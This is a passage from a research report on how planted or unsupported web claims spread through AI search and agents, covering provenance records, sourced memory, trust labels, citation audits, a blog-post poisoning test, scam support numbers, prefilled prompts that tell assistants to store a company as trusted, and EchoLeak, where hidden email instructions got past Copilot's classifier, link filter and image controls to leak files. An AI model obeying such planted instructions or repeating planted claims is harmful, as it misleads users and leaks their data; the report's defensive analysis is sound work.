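A grounding model could pass the main agent a structured record instead of a paragraph. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested such records in a chain of five model calls, each writing a summary for the next. They used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. In the plain version, each call received only the previous text. In the other, each call received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return all of these as JSON.

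Some chains used one small open model throughout, and another used five different ones in a fixed order. By the fifth summary, the results were:

| | One model, plain text | One model, with record | Five models, plain text | Five models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Original plus added information | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
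| Contradicted the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |

In the plain-text chains, small models readily added details to a claim that had no support. The record nearly eliminated this, but it is unclear which part of it helped. In the mixed chain, the first three models preserved the claim's meaning every time, possibly because a model that has to fill in a field called "claim" simply copies what it received. Cao and Dou didn't test a JSON format without the provenance fields, and they leave measuring each component's contribution to future work.

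The models had to copy the record themselves and sometimes failed to. In the mixed chain, all the provenance fields survived in nearly 100% of outputs from the first three models but only 64.6% from the fourth, Mistral 7B. The figure for the last model was 99.9%, but the test compared each output with what that model had received, so a faithful copy of a record that Mistral had already damaged would pass. Code could instead carry the fields past the models, leaving them to produce only the text. That would remove this source of error, and it is closer to what CaMeL and FIDES do.

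Cao and Dou make clear that the framework neither verifies claims nor stops them. If it worked perfectly on the heater rumour, the main agent would still receive the exact claim that Tarnwick recalled the T4, marked as unsupported and credited to the forum. Someone would first have to assign the unsupported label, whereas in the test FEVER supplied the labels. The experiment also didn't measure whether the last model treated unsupported claims more cautiously when it answered a question.

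### Memory with sources attached

An agent's stored notes need the same treatment. In MEMIR, the memory by Jin and colleagues that keeps evidence, search cues and claims apart, every cue or claim x must satisfy

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

where S is the set of stored passages and sup(x) is the set of passages behind x. The program therefore rejects a claim with no passage behind it. A search may match a name or a date, but only a linked claim can enter the answer as a fact, and it brings its passages along.

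On BEAM-100K, a benchmark of very long conversations, MEMIR scored 48.3 on average, against 40.7 for the next-best system. The gap was wider on contradictory information (32.3 against 20.6) and on questions the system should decline to answer (37.5 against 25.0). On LoCoMo, another conversation benchmark, a model judge scored MEMIR below some rivals on questions that combine several facts (70.2 against 74.8 for the best rival). Writing so many separate items also takes extra computation. Both benchmarks use ordinary conversations and don't test planted text.

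The rule ensures only that a claim has a source. MEMIR could store "Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March" as a supported claim because the detractor's post is a source for it. The benefit to the agent is that the post is still attached to the claim six months later, even if the forum has since deleted the thread.

TierMem, the system presented in *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), keeps short summaries for everyday use and links each one to an unchangeable log of the original text. A router decides whether a summary is sufficient or the agent needs to read the log. On LoCoMo, TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly, against 87.3% when the agent always read the log. It used 54% fewer input tokens and took 61% less time.

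For a question about someone's allergies, the router may detect that a summary doesn't mention them. A missing warning is harder to detect, because "The T4 was recalled in March" seems to answer the shopper's question completely. A developer could add a rule that always sends safety claims back to the log, limiting the extra processing to those claims.

### When labels restrict too much

A common complaint about information-flow control is that labels can only become more restrictive. Once an agent reads one untrusted page, everything it writes afterwards is labeled untrusted, and a paragraph that paraphrases ten sources carries the combined label of all ten. Microsoft lists this as a limitation of its release, where the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the untrusted item.

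One remedy is to keep sources apart for longer. If the agent has the reading model summarise the regulator's list and the thread in separate calls, each summary keeps its own label, and the main agent can show the shopper both. This requires an extra model call for every source, and the labels merge as soon as a model writes one paragraph from both summaries.

Another approach is to find the smaller set of inputs that shaped a model's response, then generate the response again from those inputs alone. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and others that does this. If the thread is not among those inputs, the new response can carry the better label. This resembles the deletion test for citations, but because the model generates the new response without the thread, the label is correct even if the estimate of influence was wrong.

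FIDES can also limit how much information an untrusted page can pass to the planner. The planner restricts the reading model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may then let the agent act on that answer, because a single bit can't carry an injected instruction. The AgentDojo tests did not include this feature. It is a sensible defence against injected commands but does little against lies, because the detractor can still cause a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Has Tarnwick recalled the T4?"

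Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might mark a document as trusted once it passes an injection detector, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Even a perfect detector would pass the heater post, and the program would then record an anonymous rumour as trusted. Microsoft is considering labels that become less restrictive when an agent compacts its history, which needs similar care. Summarising removes text without checking it, so raising a label for that reason alone would be semantic laundering by the program.

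Finally, the program can ask a person. Microsoft's release can turn a blocked action into a request for approval that gives the reason for the block. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and that attackers can persuade them to approve. Coarse labels weaken this remedy as well, because they block more harmless actions and so produce more requests.

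## What has been observed in products in use

A program can record the source of every sentence in an answer, but a shopper sees only what the product displays, which is usually a link and sometimes no sign of a source.

### What reaches the user

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer developers a search tool that attaches links to specific parts of an answer, but their rules for displaying those links differ. In 2025, OpenAI's guide required citations to be visible and clickable. Anthropic's guide required developers to cite the original source when they displayed an answer directly, but gave them more discretion if they had reworked the answer or combined it with other material. Google lets developers choose how the links appear.

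Under Anthropic's exception, the firm rule may stop applying as soon as a grounding model hands its cited answer to a main agent, because the main agent will nearly always rework it.

OpenAI's tool can also return a list of every page it consulted, which is often longer than the list of pages the answer cites. In the Cornell study, OpenAI's research agent hardly ever cited forums, and lists like this could help settle whether it also hardly ever reads them.

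The products described in the first section leave different traces of the source in the final answer:

| Product | What the answering model receives | What the answer shows of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Google's grounding interface | Search results | Links on stretches of text, in a form the developer chooses |
| Anthropic's web fetch tool | The page's text, title and address | Citations, if the developer turns them on |
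| OpenClaw | The page's text inside a warning | Whatever the agent mentions |
| Gemini's command-line agent | Another model's summary, with titles and addresses | Whatever the agent mentions |
| Claude Code's web fetch | Usually another model's answer about the page | Whatever the agent mentions |

OpenClaw writes its warning for the model, so the user learns of it only if the model passes it on. In the first two rows, a link to the heater thread would look different from a link to the regulator's list mainly in its address, and the shopper would have to know which address deserves more trust.

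Documentation describes how a product should work, and companies can change the product without notice. Finding out how often a product's links support the sentences next to them requires checking a sample of its answers.

### Audits without an attacker

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) ran one of the largest such checks, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and 31% had a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing, misleading or wrong source.

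Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the other three products, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each product supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall figure doesn't describe any of the four well.

The broadcasters collected the answers in mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. The questions asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which most people don't do. The raters also worked for organisations whose reporting these products use, so they had a stake in the result. The 31% includes both missing links and wrong ones, which are different failures. A missing link leaves the shopper with nothing to check, while a link to the regulator beside a false recall gives her a reason to believe the recall.

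Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) reported a still higher error rate in *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, published by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They gave extracts from news articles to eight search products and asked each to identify the article, its publisher, its date and its URL. The products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Tracing an extract back to its article is harder than linking to a page the system has just read, so this figure does not measure the error rate for citations in ordinary answers.

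Rao and colleagues report a much lower figure for invented links, but it measures only whether the cited page existed. The three figures measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether products improved between the studies.

No one was attacking the products in any of these audits. The broadcasters' raters judged accuracy separately from sourcing, so they could have caught a false claim that was properly sourced, as long as they knew the facts.

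### The hot-dog test

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested what happens when a page that an AI tool links to is false. He had received a tip that changing what AI tools tell people could be as easy as publishing a blog post. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which ranked him first in an invented South Dakota contest. He describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

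Germain wrote the article in 20 minutes, according to Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian summary of his later reporting. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* recounts that ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim by the next day. Germain reported that Claude was not fooled.

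He also reported that Gemini didn't cite a source for the information. The other systems that repeated the claim linked to his article but rarely mentioned that it was the only source. Those citations were accurate, as a citation to the heater thread would be.

Some of the answers suggested that the article might be a joke. Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while the systems seemed to take it more seriously. This resembles Zhu's result with forged labels, where some models accepted a document's description of itself. But it is much weaker evidence, because Germain had no second article without the line to compare, and live products give different answers to the same question from hour to hour.

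Claude's better result is also hard to interpret. Claude may have retrieved the article and rejected it as unreliable, or its search may never have returned it. An outsider who sees only the answer can't tell which happened, and only the first would suggest that Claude would reject the next false page.

The topic helped Germain because nobody else had reason to rank technology journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat. As with a T4 recall that nobody has denied, no correct source contradicted the false one. A false claim about a well-covered subject would face more competing sources, but one successful joke is not enough to estimate how often those sources would prevail.

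Germain's investigation also found more serious uses of the trick, which Dnes.bg reports had affected answers about the safety of medical supplements and about retirement finances. Lily Ray, a search consultant quoted there, says that AI tools often rely on a single web page or social media post. These examples make it harder to dismiss the test as something that works only on topics with little other coverage. Because reporters went looking for them, the examples show that people use the technique but not how often it works.

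### Google's response

On 15 May 2026, Google revised its spam policies to define spam as including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the revision added no new rules but applied existing ones, including those on hidden text, mass-produced content and inauthentic mentions, to AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to ForkLog, sites that break the rules may lose their ranking or disappear from the results.

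Google told the BBC that it had long applied its spam protections to AI features and was only clarifying this. Germain thought that Google and other companies were doing more behind the scenes, but he found people still using the same techniques.

Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, reports that in late October an interviewer asked Mueller, a Google search specialist, about tactics such as listicles, in which a company might rank its own product first. Mueller replied that Google's systems would eventually catch up, and he advised site owners against such shortcuts.

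Google's policy lets it penalize a page after identifying it as spam. Hidden text is fairly easy for a program to find, but Germain's article and the heater post are both ordinary visible prose. Recognizing either as manipulation requires knowing that the contest or recall never happened. The policy's wording also covers only Google Search, not the Gemini app, where Germain's lie also appeared. Still, a page removed from Google's index should be harder for Gemini to find.

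News coverage may have corrected the hot-dog claim faster than any policy. On 25 February, an anonymous commenter under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that described the hot-dog article as a deliberate fake and explained the experiment. By then, many web pages explained the hoax. This single answer doesn't prove a reversal, since Grok may never have repeated the lie, but it is consistent with true sources starting to outnumber the false one. Tarnwick can't count on a similar correction, because a forum post may never get international press coverage.

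### False support numbers

Criminals use the same weakness to put their own phone numbers into answers. In September 2026, the security company Vigilance Security described a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery. According to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, the attackers publish posts, PDFs, reviews and fake help pages that contain contact details they control, and use search-ranking techniques to get this material noticed. When someone asks a chatbot how to reach an airline, it may find one of these pages and give the attackers' number.

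Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports the same research without naming the campaign. The researchers found active attacks aimed at 374 brands, mostly airlines, travel companies and banks, with thousands of new posts a day. Some posts put emojis or unusual characters inside the phone numbers. A filter that searches for a known scam number as plain digits would miss these, but the AI system still presents the number as reliable. AI systems can also keep using cached copies of a post after a website removes the original.

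The researchers rang some of the numbers. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, the people who answered offered help with flight bookings or bank accounts, and the conversation could then turn to payment card details. Globes describes a less obvious fraud, in which the call centre offers the legitimate service but charges far more than the official rate. A customer whose flight does get changed might never realise she had called the wrong company.

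This campaign could also get past two defences that looked promising in the experiments. One is to prefer more authoritative sources, but the attackers post on government and university websites. The other is to require several independent sources, but the attackers also post the same number on forums, social networks and review pages, so a system that counts websites would become more confident in a number that comes from one group.

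It would be better to check whether the source has the authority to state the number, as an airline does for its own support line and a university does not. Following the same principle as PIPES, a program could accept a support number only from the company's official website, though few claims have such an obvious best source.

Other companies have found the same technique at work:

- F-Secure, which sells security software, asked ChatGPT for airline support numbers in February 2026. Several were fraudulent. One number appeared for more than one airline, and the person who answered claimed to be Microsoft support.
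- Gizmodo describes a report by Aurascape, an AI security company, which found scam numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.
- Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* traces a false Apple Pay number in an AI Overview to PDFs on 14 websites that attackers had probably compromised, including local government and university sites.

These findings are good evidence that the attack works on real products. They don't confirm the figure of 374 brands, which IlSoftware.it notes is Vigilance's own count, not an independent one. The figure may also include targeted brands whose customers never received a false phone number. Kurir reports that the researchers found tens of thousands of pages but that nobody knows how many people have fallen for them. All four companies sell security products or services, so they have an interest in finding threats, though F-Secure and the Vigilance researchers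 usefully rang the numbers.

Graphika had tracked the same Apple Pay number in nearly identical scams since at least November 2016, years before AI Overviews existed. The AI Overview changed how the scam was presented. It combined the scam number with legitimate advice and listed it as a main contact, so a reader had no separate suspicious document to notice.

The Vigilance researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its programme that rewards reports of security flaws. That position is defensible, because the programme covers flaws in Google's own systems and a false number on a university website isn't one. Google's spam policy does cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, so the spam team may be the right place for the report. But Google controls whether its AI presents an unverified number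 as a company's support line, and changing that would protect people from pages that nobody has reported yet.

OpenAI closed its report because the findings were "not reproducible", on the grounds that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. The objection has some force, since one screenshot says little about what other users will see. But failing to reproduce an answer a few times is also weak evidence that the attack has stopped. If an attack works on 30% of queries and the queries are independent, the chance that five checks in a row miss it is

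(1 − 0.30)⁵ ≈ 17%

The Cornell experiments suggest that a success rate of this size is realistic. A company investigating such a report would need to repeat the query many times and record how often the false answer appears. It could also check its logs to see which pages the system retrieved.

### Links that lead to the attacker

When a chatbot gives a scam phone number, a careful user can follow the citation and notice that an airline's support line appears in a PDF on a university website. In other scams, the cited site is itself fraudulent. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found links to fake copies of real shopping sites in ChatGPT's results. The fake sites later disappeared from ChatGPT's search index.

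According to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites*, Microsoft's researchers also found that criminals had copied the websites of popular free PC tools, and that chatbots recommended the copies to people looking for the tools. Downloading the program gave the attackers remote access to the victim's computer, and in some cases they used the computer to mine cryptocurrency. The article doesn't say whether chatbots mentioned the sites because the criminals had planted text for AI systems or because the sites ranked well in search.

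Opening the link helps someone checking the heater rumour, but here it takes the user to a convincing copy of the site she expected. A support checker would also approve the citation, because the fake shop sells the product and the fake download page offers the tool. The user needs to compare the site's address with one from another source, such as a receipt or a bookmark.

### Instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons

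Planted text can also enter through the user's own message. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. The button is a link that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

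Suppose the rival heater company puts such a button on its buying guide. The shopper clicks it and gets a reasonable summary, but her assistant also stores a note that the rival is a reliable authority on heaters. When she asks months later which heater is safest, the assistant may favour the rival's pages and cite them accurately, but the answer won't show why it chose them.

Most of the defences in earlier sections would not stop this. A warning around web pages covers text the agent fetches, but this text arrives as though the shopper had typed it. Keeping message roles in separate fields wouldn't help, because the software would correctly file the prompt under "user". CaMeL and FIDES assume the user's messages are trustworthy. The program would need to treat a prompt from an outside link as untrusted until the user has read and approved it, and to ask again before storing anything in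 memory.

Microsoft found more than 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools make them easy to produce. PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* reports that the observations covered 60 days and that the industries included health, finance and legal services. The companies were real businesses promoting themselves, so criminals are not the only ones with an incentive to use hidden prompts.

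Microsoft's count of 50 prompts doesn't show how common the practice is. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, Microsoft looked at AI-related links in email traffic. That sample would miss a website button if nobody emailed its link. Calculating a rate would also require the number of links Microsoft examined. The 50 prompts are attempts, and whether an assistant stored the instruction, and whether it later changed a recommendation, depends on the product and its defences at the time.

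### EchoLeak

A link can also leak information. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft had already fixed. An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with confidential files. The instructions made Copilot put information from those files into the address of an image. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address and the information in it towards the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

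Microsoft already had protections against this, but they worked only on the cases their designers had expected. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the researchers worded the email as though it were addressed to the employee and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed an alternative way of writing them. A third protection restricted where images could come from, but the researchers got around it by going through one of Microsoft's own services.

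In the Zenity attack on the same product, the citation led the employee to believe false bank details. EchoLeak stole data through the part of the display that normally shows links and images, and the answer didn't need to persuade anyone. A product that shows live links and images therefore also needs code that controls which addresses they may contact. Confidentiality labels like those in FIDES address the problem more directly, because they forbid sending data from an internal file to an outside address, however the model writes the link.

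EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. The demonstration showed that the attack path existed in a widely used product in 2025, but it gave no success rate. Microsoft closed that particular path.

### How often users meet planted text

Companies that run search systems are in the best position to measure how common these attacks are. ForkLog mentions that Google reported in April 2026 that it was already detecting indirect prompt injection. A number of detections would still not be enough to estimate the risk to users, because a planted page does no harm if no product retrieves it, and a retrieved page does little if the answer ignores it. The share of answers that repeat an attacker's text is

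P(repeated) = P(retrieved) × P(repeated | retrieved)

Most of the experiments in this report measure the second term. The first term depends on what people ask and how much planted text the search system lets through.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product retrieves planted text for one question in 10,000 and repeats it 40% of the time. Then 99.996% of its answers are free of planted claims, and an audit of 3,000 ordinary questions would most likely find none. If the product answers a billion questions a day, it still repeats an attacker's claim in 40,000 answers. Its operator could estimate both rates from a random sample of its logs if someone checked the retrieved pages. An outsider can measure the second rate by planting a test page, as Germain roughly did, but can't estimate the first without seeing what other users ask.

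## Studies of how readers use citations and warnings

If an AI answer repeats the false T4 recall and links to the forum thread, the shopper has to look at the link to discover that the only source is an anonymous post. Most people rarely look at the links.

### How often people open a cited source

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) provides the best-known figure for how often readers click on cited sources. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google shows with its search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of their visits to such pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

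Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March. It also counted only the first three cited links. More importantly, the 1% figure averages over all kinds of searches. Someone with a possibly dangerous heater in the bedroom might check sources far more often than someone who wants to know how many ounces are in a pound.

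Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. Longer searches and questions produce summaries more often, which could have explained the difference in clicks. After they allowed for this and for each person's habits, the odds of clicking on a result were still about half as high when a summary appeared. The data are observational, so they don't prove that the summary caused the difference.

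An experiment from early 2026, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), gives better evidence about the cause. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up, and hardly anyone noticed. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for those whose overviews were hidden. The share of these searches that ended without a visit to any outside site was 72% with the overview visible and 54% with it hidden. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike.

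In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that citations inside the overviews produced about 8% of all clicks. They don't specify what "all clicks" includes. If they meant the 0.38 outside clicks per search, people clicked about three citations for every 100 overviews, which is more than Pew found but still very few.

People used to click on results to get the answer, so a fall in clicks doesn't exactly measure a fall in checking. However, a shopper who got her answer that way would at least have seen the thread itself.

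People report more careful habits than these figures suggest. EMARKETER's *Most consumers are seeing AI summaries in search results* cites a 2025 survey in which 49% of US adults said they still check traditional links when they use AI search. Both findings could be accurate, since someone who checks links for one answer in 50 could truthfully say she still checks them.

### Checking in experiments

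In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Of the 197 who saw citations, 42% checked at least one, but they checked citations on only 9.8% of the answers. The study counted a citation as checked when a participant moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even so, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each system's references. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, and satisfaction ratings don't measure whether the students believed the answers.

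| Study | Setting | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | People's own Google searches | Clicking on a cited link | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Paid participants with their own questions | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students told to judge accuracy | Clicking, on the system with the most clicks | About 12% |
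| Ouyang and Narechania | Same | Hovering, on the same system | About 22% |

The rates are higher in the experiments, where people knew they were being studied. Hovering is also easier than clicking and reveals less. A shopper who hovers over the heater citation may see that it leads to a forum, but not that the account that posted there has no history or that someone has disputed the story.

### Citations and trust

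Ding and colleagues randomly gave participants answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links that a search engine had found for the answer, and others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance.

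The abstract says that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the detailed results are less clear. In the paper's regression, citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, so random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than none. The paper doesn't test that difference directly. Judging by the spread of the ratings, its standard error is at least 0.1, so it could easily be chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes all its results look more certain than they are. The study gives moderate evidence that relevant citations raise trust a little, and weak evidence that random ones do.

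Participants who checked a citation gave the answer lower ratings on average. Checking may have exposed problems, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. People who checked a random citation didn't rate the chatbot's next answers any lower, so finding one irrelevant link seems to have done little to make them doubt later answers.

The larger dataset is from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. On their website, people asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems side by side and could vote for the better one. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which here takes the form

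P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx))

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two systems, x is the difference between the answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is the weight of that feature. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If two systems are otherwise equal, one unit of the paper's scaled difference gives the answer with more citations about a 55% chance of winning.

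For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations (weight 0.27) almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). The number of citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Answers did slightly better when they cited social media and community platforms and slightly worse when they cited Wikipedia, so being on a forum may not count against the detractor's post.

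These are correlations, and longer answers, which have more room for citations, also won more often. A vote for an answer also doesn't mean the voter believed every sentence. But together with Ding's results, these correlations make it doubtful that people judge a citation by whether it supports the claim, let alone by whether the source is right.

### Warnings shown to readers

A product could warn readers directly instead of relying on them to open the cited source. Much of the research on such warnings uses news headlines, so it applies to AI answers only by analogy.

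*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) compared a general warning about misleading articles with tags on particular headlines. A "Rated false" tag lowered belief in the tagged headline more than a "Disputed" tag did. The general warning also lowered belief in true headlines. A general disclaimer that AI can make mistakes could have the same drawback.

Specific tags may have a different side effect. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that when only some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the unmarked false ones as more accurate. Clayton and colleagues found no such effect from their tags. If the effect carries over to AI answers, a product that flags a few doubtful sentences but misses the heater story could make that story more believable.

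*Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) reports that people who had seen a false headline once before rated it as more accurate, even when it was labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. A shopper who sees the recall story in several AI answers could likewise come to believe it, even if it is labeled each time.

Labels on the source have also had mixed results. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett and colleagues (2022) gave people a browser extension that displayed reliability ratings for news sites. On average, the ratings did not lead people to choose better sites or hold fewer false beliefs, although the heaviest users of unreliable sites shifted towards better ones. Such ratings apply to whole sites, and a forum is hard to rate as a whole because it mixes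 accurate and invented posts.

One experiment did test specific warnings in AI answers. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti et al., 2023), people researched products with an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong information. When the tool coloured parts of its answer according to the model's confidence, people noticed many more of the errors and made better decisions. This is encouraging, but the errors were the model's own. A model that has copied the recall accurately from the thread may be highly confident in every word, and the colours would then reassure the shopper.

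Some products may show no warnings, even on sensitive topics. Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy, which found that AI Overviews appeared in 84% of results and often lacked medical safeguards or warnings.

### People and designs that check more

The low click rates are averages, and some groups do much better. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched historians, professional fact-checkers and Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, where a professional logo or an official-looking address could mislead them. The fact-checkers soon left the page and searched for what others said about it. The study had 45 participants and didn't test AI answers, but it suggests that how readers check matters as well as how often. In the heater example, a reader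 who searched as the fact-checkers did would find the regulator's recall list, while one who read the thread carefully might find only a detailed and plausible story.

The number of citations shown can also affect how much people check. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 58% of participants who saw five citations per answer hovered over at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one per answer. The researchers assigned the number of citations at random, so it probably caused the difference, although participants who saw five were also more likely to hover over one by accident. Adding links to encourage checking could backfire if people also like answers better because they have more links, as the *Search Arena* votes suggest.

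The summary's position seems to matter too. In the study by Agarwal and Sen, hiding an AI Overview at the top of the page raised outside clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Hiding one lower down made no difference, with about 0.7 clicks either way. Google had chosen the positions, so the kind of question may explain part of the difference. Putting the sources above the summary would be a simple design to test properly.

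People may check sources even less when a search product is more like a chatbot. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode, where people clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google. Many people dropped out of that group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Companies may have little commercial reason to encourage users to check sources. Hiding the overviews did not change people's satisfaction or their ratings of information quality, so users probably wouldn't complain about a design that led them to open fewer sources.

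### An honest link to a false page

Suppose 1,000 shoppers read that Tarnwick recalled the T4, with an accurate link to the thread. At Pew's rate, about ten of them would open a cited source. The rate could be several times higher for a question about fire safety, but most shoppers would still rely on the sentence alone. Those who open a source may choose a different link, since 88% of the summaries in Pew's study cited at least three sources. If the link also makes the other readers slightly more confident, as the trust experiment suggests, an accurate citation could help the detractor on balance.

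Stating the source's weakness in the sentence itself would probably help more. If the answer says that one anonymous forum user claims there was a recall and that the regulator's list doesn't show one, all 1,000 shoppers get information that only a few would have found through the link.

None of these studies tested that, because none of them used sources written by an attacker. Ding and colleagues varied whether the links were relevant, not whether the answers were true, and the *Search Arena* voters judged whatever the systems happened to find. The missing experiment would give people an AI answer about an invented product such as the T4, based on a page planted to deceive them. It would randomly vary the presentation: no citation, an honest link to the forum, a laundered link to the regulator, a general warning, or a sentence that names the anonymous source. As in the test proposed earlier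 for models, it would also need a genuine recall, shown to half the participants, so that the researchers could measure

discernment = average belief in true recalls − average belief in false recalls

The researchers should also record who opened the link and what each person then decided to do with the heater.
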